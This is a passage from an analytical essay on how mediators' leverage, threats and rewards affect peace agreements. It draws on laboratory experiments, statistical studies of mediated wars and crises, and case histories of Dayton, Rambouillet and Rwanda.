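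Some of these differences may come from rank, because the students who could impose a result were also the managers' boss. Conlon and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects. The experiment also cannot show whether threats work or whether people resent a forced settlement, because the students were dealing with programs that would have made the same concessions whatever the students wrote.

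### Rewards, penalties and taking sides

The great power in the dam dispute can reward or punish, but it cannot impose an agreement. A reward widens the bargaining range as much as a penalty of the same size, but the two may affect the pace of the talks differently. A state that thinks the great power will pay for its next concession has a reason to withhold that concession until the money is offered, while a state that expects a penalty for stalling has a reason to concede now.

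In *Chilling and hastening*, Harris and Carnevale (1990) studied negotiations in which third parties could reward or punish the negotiators. If rewards do discourage concessions, the timing of an offer matters, because a mediator who announces a generous aid budget at the start of the talks gives both sides something to hold out for.

Mediators change their methods under time pressure. *From the Field to the Laboratory* (Putnam, Olekalns and colleagues, 2020) describes a 1988 experiment by Carnevale and Conlon that followed mediators over six rounds. At first the mediators mostly left the parties alone or looked for solutions that suited both. As the deadline approached, they turned to pressuring the parties and offering them compensation. Time pressure alone may therefore lead a mediator to use leverage it had not planned to use.

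Other experiments varied whose side the third party seemed to be on. In a 1994 study by Arad and Carnevale, students read a proposal for settling the conflict over Jerusalem that either favoured Israeli preferences or treated both sides evenly. The proposal supposedly came from the president of the American Jewish Congress, the president of the Arab League or the Swiss prime minister. Pro-Israeli students trusted the third party more when the proposal favoured Israel, while students who took neither side trusted it more when the proposal was even-handed.

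A mediator can therefore look impartial to outsiders but untrustworthy to the people it is trying to help. The study included no pro-Arab students, but if they had judged proposals in the same way, no proposal could have won the full trust of both camps. Putnam and colleagues add that in Carnevale's experiments a mediator with closer ties to one side could still, under some conditions, get concessions from both. This is consistent with Tashkent and Rhodesia, where parties accepted mediators who were friendly with their opponents.

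In a 2003 study, Wilkenfeld and colleagues examined historical crises and also had people act out a crisis with mediators trained in different styles. They concluded that manipulation generally had a stronger effect than facilitation on how crises were managed. The simulation was closer to real diplomacy than experiments in which people divide points, because the players dealt with richer problems. But it ended with the session, so the players never had to live with an agreement after the mediator left.

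### Hostility without power

Powerful mediators are often unpleasant, which makes it hard to tell whether their threats or their manner produced a result. Zhang, Gino and Norton varied only the mediator's manner in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Hostile Mediators* (2017). Students negotiated in text chats with a mediator who was hostile, neutral or nice (Resolution Systems Institute, *Tough Love*, 2016). In some sessions a computer played the mediator or the other negotiator, but the students believed everyone was human.

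The hostile mediator had no authority. In a script quoted in a Wolters Kluwer article, he tells the negotiators that he cannot decide their "dumb dispute" and that they seem incapable of making smart decisions. Even so, Scientific American reports that 85 per cent of negotiators with a hostile mediator reached an agreement, compared with 59 per cent of those with a nice one.

Zhang and her colleagues explain this with the old idea of a common enemy. Negotiators who were insulted together felt more connected to each other and became more willing to agree. The effect disappeared when the mediator was hostile to only one of them.

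The same thing could happen when a mediator makes threats. If the great power threatens both small states with a tariff, they may settle partly because they have come to dislike the great power more than they dislike each other. A researcher would then attribute the agreement to the tariff when shared resentment also contributed. Threatening only one state would not create this shared resentment, and might make the other state look like the great power's ally. However, two people in a chat room can easily laugh off a stranger's insults together, while two governments that depend on the mediator's markets may be too frightened to join forces against it.

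The data are another concern because researchers have alleged falsification in other papers that Gino co-authored. On Many Co-Authors' page about the paper, Zhang stated in 2023 that she had collected and analysed all the data and that only she had access to the files. Norton also attested to this. Their statements address the concern about Gino's involvement, but a successful replication would be better evidence that the effect is real.

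### An optimal mediator in the laboratory

In the most direct test of the formal models, the mediator had no leverage. Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, had 144 people, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College, play Hörner and colleagues' game for money. The payoffs matched the earlier example, with 100 points to divide and 70 left after a war.

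The mediator was a computer that followed the best rule from the theory, and the experimenters displayed this rule on a screen throughout. In one version of the game, half of the players were strong on average, so the computer used the rule in the previous section's table. In theory, this rule brings peace in 87.5 per cent of disputes.

In the other version, only a third of players were strong. A weak player has more to gain from bluffing here, because the opponent is probably weak too, so the rule has to be harsher. The computer always walked out when both players said they were strong. When only one did, it offered that player 70 points three-quarters of the time and otherwise walked out. The theory predicts peace in 78 per cent of disputes.

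Each group of 12 played 20 rounds with the computer and 20 rounds of direct talks, in which players sent each other messages and then made demands. They also played with human mediators chosen from among themselves. Everyone got a new random opponent each round. Half the groups played with the computer before the direct talks and half after. Participants earned an average of $28, including $10 for turning up.

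| | Direct talks | Human mediator | Computer mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak players who reported honestly (half of players strong) | 31% | 38% | 57% |
| Weak players who reported honestly (a third strong) | 30% | 49% | 64% |
| Disputes that ended in peace (half strong) | 57% | 50% | 55% |
| Disputes that ended in peace (a third strong) | 49% | 40% | 46% |

Consistent with the theory, weak players were about twice as willing to admit their weakness to a computer that kept it confidential as to an opponent who could exploit it. But the computer led to no more peace than direct talks did. The small differences were not statistically significant, and both led to far less peace than the theory predicted for the computer.

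### Why more honesty did not bring more peace

One reason is that many weak players still lied. Each lie raised the chance that the computer would receive two reports of strength and withdraw.

In the version with equal numbers of strong and weak players, more damage came from strong players who reported honestly but then rejected more than a third of the equal splits they were offered. The rule is supposed to prevent this by keeping them unsure whether their opponent is weak. But even if everyone is honest, strong players do exactly as well by fighting as by accepting.

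The rule therefore has no margin for error. Suppose that 4 in 10 weak players claim to be strong. A strong player who is offered an equal split now faces a weak opponent about 46 per cent of the time instead of 43, because the computer offers equal splits more often when both players claim to be strong than when only one does. The strong player then expects about 51 points from fighting and does slightly better by rejecting the offer.

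A strong player that expects other strong players to refuse an equal split should refuse it too, even if every player has told the truth. Its answer makes no difference against a strong opponent, since there will be a war anyway, and against a weak opponent it can win 70 points by fighting. If every player were honest but no strong player accepted an equal split, the rate of peace would fall from 87.5 per cent to about 56 per cent.

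The actual players lied more than this, but they also accepted more often. In theory, any lying should have led strong players to refuse every equal split, yet they accepted nearly 60 per cent of them. Casella and colleagues considered whether risk aversion explained this, but found little sign of it in the players' other choices. A simpler explanation is that the players lost very little by accepting.

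In the version with fewer strong players, the problem was instead that about a third of strong players' messages did not report their strength. These players then usually rejected whatever the computer proposed. This did not lower their payoff against a weak opponent, because a strong player could get the same 70 points by fighting as by reporting honestly and reaching an agreement. The weak opponent, however, lost the 30 points that an agreement would have given it. Casella and colleagues suggest that some strong players may have wanted to start the war themselves instead of leaving the decision to the computer.

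In both versions, more than nine in ten strong players and 64 per cent of weak players lost less than 5 per cent of what they could have earned by responding perfectly to the others. Their choices were far from random, but the best possible rule for perfectly calculating players fails when players are only nearly perfect.

A less ambitious rule might work better in practice. Casella and colleagues propose that the mediator make offers that the parties are clearly better off accepting, even though this would produce less peace in theory. They also describe an experiment by Blume, Lai and Lim in which only one side had private information. A mediator who garbled that side's messages made people more honest and moderately raised their payoffs, so confidentiality can help in a simpler setting.

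Leverage could also provide the missing margin. In the example where 4 in 10 weak players bluff, a 2-point penalty for fighting would cut a strong player's expected payoff from war to about 49. That player would then prefer the equal split, as long as they expected other strong players to accept it too. If strong players all habitually refused, a penalty this small would not change their minds. The experiment did not include such a penalty, though adding one would have been a natural way to compare a mediator with leverage to one without it.

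### Human mediators who would rather not quit

The human mediators did worse than the computer. Each earned 60 points if the players accepted a proposal, 20 if they rejected it and 40 for walking out, so walking out made sense when a proposal was likely to fail. But the mediators had not announced any rule, and the players could not know how the mediators would respond to a report.

When both players said they were strong, human mediators in the half-strong version walked out 36 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the computer. In the other version, where the computer always walked out, human mediators were even more lenient. Weak players lied to human mediators more often than to the computer, and peace was about 8 percentage points less common than in direct talks.

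This gives some support to Kydd's doubt that a mediator who wants peace can commit to abandoning the talks. But it is not a fair test of professionals, because these mediators were beginners who dealt with strangers for a single round and so had no reputation for quitting to build or protect. An experienced mediator who has walked out before may find it easier to convince the parties that it will do so again.

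### What students playing for small sums cannot show

People have little reason to avoid a mistake that costs a few cents. Governments may calculate more carefully, which could make the optimal rule work better or, as the experiment suggests, worse. Strong players kept the peace partly by accepting equal splits that a careful calculator would have refused. But a government that fears a ruinous war may accept an equal split even when its chances look slightly favourable. Experiments with small prizes cannot show which effect would be larger.

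Students also negotiate for themselves, while diplomats answer to people at home. Putnam and colleagues describe experiments in which negotiators used more threats and arguments when the people they represented could watch them. A delegation in the dam dispute might therefore resist a tariff threat made in public that it would have given in to in private. None of the experiments described here on powerful third parties tested this.

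The short time span of these experiments is a more serious limitation for studying coercion. McGillicuddy and colleagues compared how people behaved during the hearing, and in the laboratory studies agreements ended with the session. An experimenter could test whether pressure produces lasting agreements by having two people settle under the threat of a penalty, removing the penalty a few rounds later, and giving each of them the chance to reopen the deal. A second group could settle without a threat and get the same chance.

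Studying fear of the mediator itself would require an even longer experiment. In the sessions at Columbia, weak players could admit their weakness to the computer knowing it would never use the admission against them in a later game. A small state that tells a great power how badly it needs a settlement has no such assurance. An experiment on this implicit coercion would need a third party that met the same people repeatedly, remembered what they had told it and had some power over their later earnings. The experimenter could then see whether people became less honest or conceded more, even if the third party never made a threat.

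## Statistical studies of mediated wars and crises

With records of past wars and crises, researchers can track an agreement for years after the mediator has left, which they could not do in the laboratory sessions. But these mediators were not assigned at random, and researchers have to work out what each one did from newspapers and histories.

### How researchers code a war

The International Crisis Behavior project covers crises between states from 1918 onward. In its definition, a crisis begins when a government sees a threat to its basic values, has limited time to respond and thinks fighting has become more likely. For each mediated crisis, coders record whether the mediator's style was facilitation, formulation or manipulation, and whether the parties signed a formal agreement. They count tension as reduced if the same adversaries have no new crisis within five years.

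*Introducing the Civil Wars Mediation (CWM) dataset* (DeRouen, Bercovitch and Pospieszna, 2011) records about 460 mediations in civil wars between 1946 and 2004. The dataset includes 319 episodes in which a government and an armed opponent fought over territory or control of the state and at least 25 people died in battle. Coders searched news archives, and at least two of them looked at each case.

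The dataset classifies each mediation by its main strategy. The mediator mainly carried information in 39 per cent of cases and controlled the procedure in 53 per cent, for example by setting the agenda or choosing where to meet. Only 8 per cent of mediations were mainly "directive", the most assertive category and the closest to manipulation. A mediator who carried messages for months and then made one decisive threat could easily be classified as mainly carrying information, although the dataset also lists secondary strategies.

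About 37 of the 460 mediation attempts (8 per cent) were forceful, so the evidence on forceful mediation in civil wars is thinner than the size of the dataset suggests. Mediators were also active in only 92 of the 319 episodes, an average of five attempts per mediated war, and repeated attempts to end the same war are not independent tests of a method.

About 24 per cent of the attempts failed. The rest produced at least a ceasefire, a partial or full settlement, or an agreement on how to continue the talks. DeRouen and colleagues also coded the state of each dispute two and five years after mediation began, on a scale from resolved to worsening. Other researchers measure how long it takes for fighting to resume. Peace in such studies usually means violence below a threshold, so a country where a rebellion kills 20 people a year may count as peaceful.

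### Early success and later failure

In *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes*, Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues (2006) analysed data on crises from 1918 to 2001. They found that manipulation favoured formal agreement and did the most to end the crisis, while facilitation favoured lasting calm. They advised mediators to combine the styles.

This left open whether mediation itself makes peace more or less durable. In the same crisis records, Wilkenfeld and colleagues had found that tension tended to be lower in the long run after mediation, but other studies had conflicting results. Beardsley (2008), in *Agreement without peace?*, tried to reconcile the findings by separating short-term effects from long-term ones. In the short run, a mediator helps the parties find terms they can accept, but also gives them artificial incentives to settle, which weaken as the mediator's influence fades. Meanwhile,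 the parties' demands change. If one small state in the dam dispute builds up its army after signing, it will want a larger share of the income, and the great power may no longer care enough to stop it from reopening the deal. Beardsley concluded that mediation can produce a less durable agreement than the parties would have reached without it.

He developed the argument in a 2011 book, *The Mediation Dilemma*, using two datasets and several historical cases, including Theodore Roosevelt's mediation between Russia and Japan in 1905. A version of the argument became common in the field. A review for EBA (2017), Sweden's expert group for aid studies, reported that coercive mediation had produced faster agreements and less violence, though some researchers said it made agreements less durable. Facilitation seemed to lead to more comprehensive and longer-lasting agreements. Svensson and Lundgren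 (2015) were more cautious in *Patterns of Peacemaking*, writing that mediation makes a short-term settlement more likely and that there is no evidence of a positive long-term effect, which is a weaker claim than that mediation does harm.

### Hazard rates and survival curves

A 2021 dispute over these findings was mainly about two ways of describing how long peace lasts. The hazard rate is the share of pairs still at peace at the start of a year that return to conflict during that year. The survival curve shows the share of all the original pairs still at peace at each date.

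In this invented example, 100 pairs of states end a crisis without a mediator, and another 100 settle under pressure from a powerful mediator.

| Year | Hazard, no mediator | Pairs still at peace | Hazard, powerful mediator | Pairs still at peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70 | 10% | 90 |
| 2 | 20% | 56 | 10% | 81 |
| 3 | 10% | 50 | 20% | 65 |
| 4 | 10% | 45 | 20% | 52 |
| 5 | 10% | 41 | 20% | 41 |

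From the third year on, the hazard is twice as high in the group that settled under pressure. Even so, 65 of these pairs are still at peace at the end of the third year, compared with 50 in the other group. The two groups draw level only at the end of the fifth year, by which time the pressured pairs have had an average of about eight more months of peace. A researcher who looked only at the hazards from the third year on would miss this and might conclude that pressure had made peace more fragile. If the hazards stayed the same, the pressured group would have fewer pairs at peace by the end of the sixth year (33, compared with 37).

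A mediator's pressure can raise the later hazard of war without causing any additional wars. In a hypothetical group of 100 pairs of adversaries, 60 will never fight again and 40 will fight soon unless someone stops them. Without a mediator, 30 of the 40 go to war in the first two years and 10 in the third. A powerful mediator holds all 40 back for two years and then loses interest, so they all go to war in the third year. The hazard that year is 40 per cent with the mediator (40 of 100) and 14 per cent without one (10 of 70), although the mediator has only postponed 30 wars.

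Ruhe and Volg (2021), in *Sticks and carrots for peace*, re-examined the published evidence on crises between states and reached a different conclusion from Beardsley's. They found that peace was substantially more stable after manipulative mediation than after crises with no mediator, though the difference shrank over time and was no longer statistically significant after several years. They found no link between lighter forms of mediation and stability.

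Ruhe and Volg also questioned the theory, arguing that the existing explanations either do not imply long-term instability or depend on unrealistic assumptions. This is a serious objection because two sides that return to war when a mediator's penalty lapses would have fought at the outset without the penalty. The mediator leaves them worse off only if something else happens, such as one side using the lull to rearm.

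In *Clarifying the mediation dilemma*, Beardsley (2021) agreed with Ruhe and Volg that survival curves make the choice facing policymakers clearer, and that lighter mediation does less for stability than his original analysis had suggested. But he objected that they had misstated some of his claims, and maintained that almost all the implications he had tested still had support. He also defended the use of changing hazard rates, arguing that without them researchers miss important ways of testing the theory.

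If a mediator's influence fades, its agreements should hold well at first and then start to fail more often than others. A survival curve can hide this rise in the hazard rate because early successes keep the share of surviving agreements high. In the table, the pressured group still has the higher survival rate at the end of the fourth year, although its lead has been shrinking for two years.

However, a government deciding whether to let a great power mediate needs to know whether it is more likely to be at peace in five years with the mediator or without. The survival curve shows this, and Ruhe and Volg have the better case on that question. The evidence suggests that the benefit of pressure fades, but it does not show that the parties would have been better off with no mediator or that the benefit disappears completely. Few pairs remain at peace long enough to be compared after many years,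 so a real difference could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

The exchange also weakens the case for facilitation. The 2006 study suggested that it was better at producing lasting calm, but Ruhe and Volg found no link between lighter mediation and stability, and Beardsley conceded that its effect was smaller than he had thought.

### Which conflicts attract powerful mediators

Selection effects could bias all these comparisons, because some mediators may take on harder wars than others. Suppose great powers mediate 80 hard wars and 20 easy ones, while small states mediate 20 hard wars and 80 easy ones. Suppose also that peace lasts in 50 per cent of hard wars and 90 per cent of easy ones when great powers mediate, compared with 40 and 80 per cent when small states do. Great powers would be more effective in both kinds of war but appear less effective overall, because peace would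 last in 58 of the 100 wars they mediate and 72 of the 100 that small states mediate.

Mediators choose among wars, and the parties choose among mediators. DeRouen and colleagues found that mediation was more likely in long wars, wars over territory and wars where another country had sent troops, and less likely when the same parties had fought an earlier war. Pospieszna and Schneider, who used the same data to study how mediators choose their strategies, also concluded that mediated conflicts are not a random sample.

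Selection can also make a mediator look more effective than it is. *Politics by Means Other than War* (Beardsley 2006) gives the example of the Camp David Accords of 1978, which US president Jimmy Carter mediated between Egypt and Israel. After five wars, both countries knew how much harm continued conflict would do. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had already risked his standing in the Arab world by visiting Jerusalem in 1977, and neither government wanted to anger the United States by letting the talks fail. Carter may have helped a great deal, but both parties were already inclined toward peace.

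The civil war in the Democratic Republic of Congo from 1998 to 2002 makes mediators look less effective. The Organization of African Unity, the United Nations, the European Union and others all failed there, and South Africa succeeded only after several rounds. But seven states and several rebel groups were fighting, which would have made any settlement difficult.

Beardsley analyzed many crises and found that mediation tends to occur when the dispute is manageable enough that success is likely, or when someone wants it for a devious reason, such as stalling. When a dispute is harder to manage, the parties that accept mediation prefer the mediators most likely to be effective. Persuasive third parties are also more likely to mediate, and to use the tactics that demand the most of them, when they have more to gain.

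When he took these choices into account, several factors that had seemed irrelevant mattered, including the type of mediator and the balance of power between the parties. Mediation worked best when the mediators with the most resources were willing to use every tactic they had and the parties were not merely stalling. This is some of the more favourable evidence for leverage, but it depends on how well the statistical model describes those choices.

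Stalling also complicates comparisons between strong and weak mediators. A government that suspects its enemy of using the talks to rearm may not want to commit fully to them, and a mediator without leverage lets it hedge. In *Intervention without leverage*, Beardsley (2009) found that weak mediators were more common in civil conflicts where one side had strong incentives to stall, for example when fighting was costly or the balance of power was shifting. He explored the problem using the 2002 ceasefire that Norway brokered in Sri Lanka. If insincere parties often end up with weak mediators, some of the failures that researchers attribute to a lack of leverage are due to the parties' insincerity.

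Researchers can compare wars of similar length and intensity, but no dataset records everything that a mediator knows when it decides to get involved. Selection models are meant to address this by estimating first which conflicts receive a mediator and then how those conflicts end, while allowing for unrecorded factors that influence both. The results are convincing only if the model includes a variable that affects whether a mediator gets involved but has no other effect on the outcome. Such variables are hard to find, because almost anything that draws a great power into a conflict could also affect how it ends. Rohner (2022), in *Mediation, Military and Money*, reviewed research in economics and political science and concluded that establishing a causal effect of mediation has proven difficult.

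### Resources, favouritism and legitimacy

Reid also analyzed data on attempts to mediate civil wars between 1989 and 2006. She distinguished between the leverage that comes from power and credibility leverage, which comes from knowing a conflict. According to Peace Science Digest, agreements lasted more than twice as long when the mediator had credibility leverage as when it did not, although they may have taken longer to reach.

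Reid's results do not justify the Digest's further advice that negotiators should always avoid mediation backed by the threat of military action. She classified mediators by the kind of leverage they had, and a rich country has capability leverage even if it never threatens anyone. The strong association between historical ties and durable peace also does not show that the ties caused the peace, since former colonial powers and old allies may mediate different kinds of wars than other mediators do.

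Isak Svensson, a Swedish peace researcher, compared the contents of agreements reached under biased and neutral mediators. An article in E-International Relations quotes his 2009 conclusion that neutral mediators do not produce agreements with provisions such as political or territorial power sharing. He argues that a neutral mediator mainly wants the war to end and may rush the parties into a thin agreement, while a biased one insists on guarantees for the side it favours. The article objects that this judges mediation only by the agreements it produces, when even a detailed power-sharing clause is of little use if nobody carries it out.

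Bias is also hard to separate from power. The peacebuilding charity Conciliation Resources notes in *Diversified mediators, mandates and ambitions* that the United Nations and other impartial mediators often have to "borrow" leverage from global or regional powers, while mediators with ties to one party have readily used their own. Differences in outcomes between biased and neutral mediators may therefore partly reflect differences in their power.

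Duursma (2020), in *African Solutions to African Challenges*, used data on all mediation efforts in Africa between 1960 and 2017 to compare African mediators in the continent's civil wars with mediators from elsewhere. African mediators usually have less money and military strength, but they were far more likely to conclude negotiated settlements, and their settlements were more likely to last. This suggests that power is not what matters most. Duursma attributes the difference to legitimacy. A mediator whose role the parties accept can keep looking for terms that satisfy both sides after a setback, and can later urge them to comply.

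*African Mediators Outperform Their Non-African Counterparts* (2020), a post on the scholarly blog Political Violence at a Glance, attributes this legitimacy to a shared commitment to sovereignty and African unity, and to opposition to imperialism. Duursma found that African mediators were especially effective when the parties were highly committed to the idea that Africans should resolve African conflicts. African mediators may also know the region better or have a stronger interest in peace in neighboring countries, but local knowledge alone would not explain this pattern.

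Leverage can still be useful when a mediator has legitimacy. The World Peace Foundation's *Partnering to make peace* describes Duursma's finding that joint efforts by African and non-African mediators did best, particularly when the two coordinated and the African side led. In his work on Sudan, Duursma suggests that outside leverage improves the prospects of success when African mediators coordinate it, but tends to displace their efforts when they do not. In the dam dispute, this would mean that a regional organisation both states accept should run the talks and decide when the great power offers money or threatens a tariff. A great power that trades with both states may be unwilling to take orders from such a mediator.

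### Fewer mediated agreements

Most of these findings come from conflicts that ended decades ago. The crisis data used in the 2006 and 2008 studies end in 2001, the civil war data end in 2004, and Reid's sample ends in 2006. In *Mediated peace agreements*, Vuković (2026) reports that the frequency of mediated conflicts and the number of mediated agreements have fallen since the early 1990s, especially between 2013 and 2021.

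Mediation has declined even though the capacity to mediate has grown. The University of Gothenburg's *Why is mediation in armed conflict declining?* describes a project on whether warring parties have become less willing to accept mediators or mediators less willing to get involved. Armed groups have become more radical and fragmented, which may reduce demand for mediation, and governments have banned more of these groups, which may reduce the supply. Svensson (2026), in *Where have all the peace agreements gone?*, adds that mediators now start fewer negotiations and achieve fewer ceasefires, and points to weaker international norms and institutions, the spread of radical armed groups and a wave of state-backed ethnic nationalism.

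These changes make it risky to apply the older results to current wars. In the 1990s, a mediator backed by the United States might face parties with no other powerful state to turn to. If rival powers now support opposite sides, a party threatened by one can seek help from another, so the same threat gives the mediator less leverage.

Vuković sees a persistent gap between signing an agreement and keeping it. He attributes durability to a combination of factors, including the mediator's legitimacy and use of leverage, who takes part in the talks, and whether the parties are in a stalemate that hurts them both and can see an attractive way out. This is plausible, but the more factors durability depends on, the harder it is to isolate the effect of coercion in a few dozen forceful mediations.

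### Why these studies do not measure voluntariness

The Civil War Mediation dataset counts a process as mediation only if the disputants seek or accept help "without resorting to physical force or invoking the authority of law". It therefore requires consent but does not record how freely the parties gave it. A government that welcomed a mediator is coded as accepting mediation, and so is one that was afraid to refuse. A strict reading of the definition might even exclude the Dayton talks, because NATO's bombing had put pressure on one of the parties.

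Coding mediation style does not fill this gap either, because the label "manipulation" can cover both a government that signed to obtain aid and one that signed to avoid an attack. The stability that Ruhe and Volg found after manipulative mediation therefore does not show that threats work, since rewards or peacekeepers sent by the mediator may account for much of it.

When coders mistake implicit coercion for facilitation, they classify some agreements made under pressure as facilitated. Comparisons of the two styles then understate the effect of coercion, whether good or bad.

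Leaders' own accounts may lead researchers to overestimate coercion. Beardsley (2010), in *Pain, pressure and political cover*, argues that leaders often want a mediator as cover for concessions that their public will dislike. A president who tells voters that the great power left him no choice may have wanted the deal all along, and a researcher who believed him would wrongly classify the agreement as coerced.

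## Case histories in which the mediator used threats

Datasets on wars and crises rarely include whom a mediator threatened or why that party gave in. Case histories can supply these details. If a delegation rejects a map on Monday, is threatened with losing its air support on Tuesday, and accepts the same map on Wednesday, we have good evidence that the threat changed its mind.

Readers cannot estimate how often threats work from case histories, because historians and journalists write mostly about famous successes and famous disasters. Suppose mediators threaten the parties in 50 disputes and 10 settle. A reader might come across 8 of the settlements and only 4 of the 40 failures, and conclude that threats work two times in three, when the true rate is one in five. A single case can still refute the claim that threats always work, or that they never do.

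### Dayton, 1995

The war in Bosnia began in April 1992, after the country's Muslims and Croats declared independence from Yugoslavia without first agreeing with the Serbs on how to divide the territory. Bosnian Serb forces captured about 70 per cent of the country within weeks. For three years, mediators proposed plans that would have left the Serbs with much less, and the Serbs refused because they expected to keep more by fighting.

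Outside governments first tried to put pressure on the Bosnian Serbs indirectly, through sanctions on Yugoslavia, which was supplying them with arms. By early 1993, the sanctions had persuaded the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević to support the mediators' plan. But he did not cut off the supplies completely and could not deliver the agreement by himself, and the Bosnian Serbs rejected the plan.

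From 1994, the United States allowed military aid to reach the Muslims and Croats, and NATO gradually increased its air strikes on Serb positions. In July 1995, Serb forces overran Srebrenica, a Muslim enclave that the United Nations had declared a safe area, and murdered about 8,000 men and boys. By September, Muslim and Croat forces had retaken enough ground to hold more than half of Bosnia.

The Bosnian Serb leaders agreed to let Milošević negotiate for them on 29 August, the day before NATO began its main bombing campaign. This timing complicates the common view that the bombing made them negotiate. They may have expected it, but their defeats on the ground and Milošević's wish to end the sanctions probably explain much of their decision.

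Unlike a tariff, which hurts one state without making its opponent stronger, air strikes on one army also help the other to win. Suppose two sides are fighting over a territory worth 1, war costs each of them 0.1, and both think the stronger side will win with probability 0.7. The stronger side expects 0.6 from war, so it rejects a plan that would give it 0.49. If bombing cuts its chance of winning to 0.35, it expects only 0.25 from war and accepts the plan. But the weaker side now expects 0.55 from war, so it refuses the 0.51 that the plan would give it.

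The mediator can solve this problem by threatening to stop the bombing if the weaker side rejects the plan. If the two sides would then have equal chances of winning, the weaker side would expect 0.4 from fighting on, so it would prefer the plan.

In November 1995, Holbrooke brought the three delegations together at the American air base in Dayton, Ohio. Milošević quickly accepted autonomy for Bosnia's Serbs instead of independence. Bosnia's Muslim president, Alija Izetbegović, was more reluctant because his side was winning. Holbrooke had warned him in October not to expect the United States to be his air force, and that continuing the war meant "shooting craps with your nation's destiny". Izetbegović gave in after the US secretary of state, Warren Christopher, told him in the last week of the talks that President Clinton would not help his government if it blocked a reasonable settlement.

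The Americans also restrained the Croats. Holbrooke urged Croatia's president, Franjo Tudjman, not to take Banja Luka, the largest Serb-held city in Bosnia. A senior Croatian official later said the army could have captured it.

The accords kept Bosnia as one country, with a Serb Republic on 49 per cent of the land and a Muslim-Croat federation on the rest. Nobody got their first choice, since the Serbs had wanted independence, the Muslims a unitary state and the Croats union with Croatia.

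Outside powers never fully removed the pressure. About 60,000 peacekeepers arrived after the signing. In 1997, the governments overseeing the accords gave an international official, the High Representative, the power to impose laws and dismiss elected politicians. Bosnia still had a High Representative and a European Union force in 2025, thirty years after Dayton. The war has not resumed, but because outside powers have stayed involved, this does not show that the agreement would hold without them.

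In 2013, Beardsley thought Bosnia was still at real risk of returning to ethnic conflict. But he considers the pressure justified because weaker mediators had failed to stop the killing. As a rule of thumb, he advises mediators to reserve leverage for stopping mass bloodshed and to apply less pressure when a lasting peace matters more than an immediate one. Bosnia's experience suggests that a mediator who uses leverage to stop mass bloodshed should also expect to stay for decades or find someone else to do so.

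### Rambouillet, 1999

Kosovo was a province of Serbia with an Albanian majority. In 1998, Serbian forces fought a rebel group, the Kosovo Liberation Army, and by late summer had driven many of its fighters into neighbouring Albania. American officials feared that Albanian civilians who had fled their homes would die of exposure that winter. Holbrooke threatened Milošević with NATO bombing, and Milošević agreed in writing to stop fighting, withdraw some of his forces and admit 2,000 unarmed monitors.

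The threat made Milošević comply, but nobody had asked the rebels to sign anything and they had no reason to stop fighting, so the war resumed. By winter they had reoccupied large areas and were attacking Serbian forces again.

In February 1999, American and European mediators called Yugoslav and Kosovo Albanian delegations to Rambouillet, near Paris. They proposed that Kosovo govern itself under the protection of NATO troops and that its future be decided after three years. The Serbs expected that decision to end in a vote for independence. The US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, threatened to bomb Yugoslavia if it refused. The Albanian delegation signed in March. Many Serbs regarded Kosovo as their historical heartland, and Yugoslavia refused.

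American officials wrongly believed that Milošević privately wanted the deal and needed a few days of bombing to convince his hardliners that he had no choice, so the Pentagon prepared for only three days of it. Leaders do sometimes use a mediator as cover for concessions they already want to make, as Beardsley argues.

Milošević's refusal is easier to understand if he also expected the bombing to be brief. Suppose that losing Kosovo would be as bad for his government as five weeks of bombing. His government would then be better off refusing if it were threatened with one week of bombing, but better off giving in if it were threatened with 11.

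NATO did bomb Yugoslavia for 11 weeks. Yugoslav forces responded by killing about 10,000 Albanians and driving some 850,000, about half of the Albanian population, out of Kosovo. NATO was attacking only from the air and could not protect them.

In June, Milošević agreed to withdraw his forces, on terms that no longer promised a decision on independence after three years. By then the punishment had become much larger and the demand somewhat smaller, so we cannot tell from this case which change led him to agree.

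The United States was now at war with one of the parties it had brought to Rambouillet. Milošević had little reason to listen to Washington as a mediator, and the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin and the Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari brought him NATO's terms. When any mediator's threat of force fails, the mediator must either carry it out and become a combatant or reveal that it was bluffing, which makes its next threat less believable.

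The agreement ended the war between Yugoslavia and NATO but did not protect Kosovo's Serbs. The 50,000 peacekeepers who came in were watching for a threat from Serbia. Returning Albanian rebels and civilians killed hundreds of Serb civilians and drove out more than 100,000, roughly half of the Serbs living in Kosovo.

### Kuperman's theory of muscular mediation

The political scientist Alan Kuperman calls the method that eventually worked in Bosnia "muscular mediation". The mediator drafts a compromise, weakens the stronger side until it accepts, and then threatens to abandon the other side if it holds out for victory.

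Kuperman builds on Zartman's theory of "ripeness", which holds that enemies rarely negotiate seriously until both are suffering and neither expects to win. Zartman suggested that a mediator might need to create such a stalemate by escalating the conflict. Kuperman argues that a mediator can sometimes get an agreement without a stalemate, as long as each side believes the mediator would prevent it from winning. At Dayton, the Muslims and Croats signed even though they had the military advantage.

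But Kuperman also thinks the method can be disastrous. An army that could massacre its enemy's civilians may hold back because it fears foreign powers will punish it. Once a mediator imposes that punishment to force a settlement, the army has less to lose from a massacre. If it is also losing ground, it has a reason to seize territory while it still can. Kuperman explains the Srebrenica massacre this way. The Serbs had wanted the Muslim enclaves since 1992 but feared intervention, and by mid-1995 foreign powers were already intervening against them.

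He thinks such a backlash is most likely when the proposed terms threaten one party's vital interests, that party can attack the other side's civilians, and the mediator has not sent enough troops to prevent it. He says mediators should not use coercion if all three conditions hold, and should be cautious if even one does. By the time of Dayton, the Serbs had been offered a continuous territory, fewer isolated enclaves remained, and a large peacekeeping force was on its way.

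His most terrible example is Rwanda. Foreign donors would give aid only if the Hutu-led government shared power with Tutsi-led rebels. In the Arusha accords of August 1993, the government agreed to give the rebels half the officers' posts and 40 per cent of the other ranks in a combined army, although Tutsi made up less than a tenth of the country's population. The mediators did not put similar pressure on the rebels to keep the agreement. In April 1994, after unidentified attackers shot down the president's plane, Hutu extremists began a genocide in which they killed at least half a million Tutsi. The 2,500 UN peacekeepers in the country were too few and too poorly equipped to stop them.

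Beardsley also thinks the mediators used too much leverage in Rwanda, but he emphasises what happened after the signing, when they lost interest and the promised peacekeepers arrived late and in small numbers. He thinks a stronger force might have saved the agreement. Kuperman agrees that the force was too small, but he also thinks the terms were dangerous. The two explanations imply different choices for a future mediator, and Rwanda alone is not enough to show which matters more.

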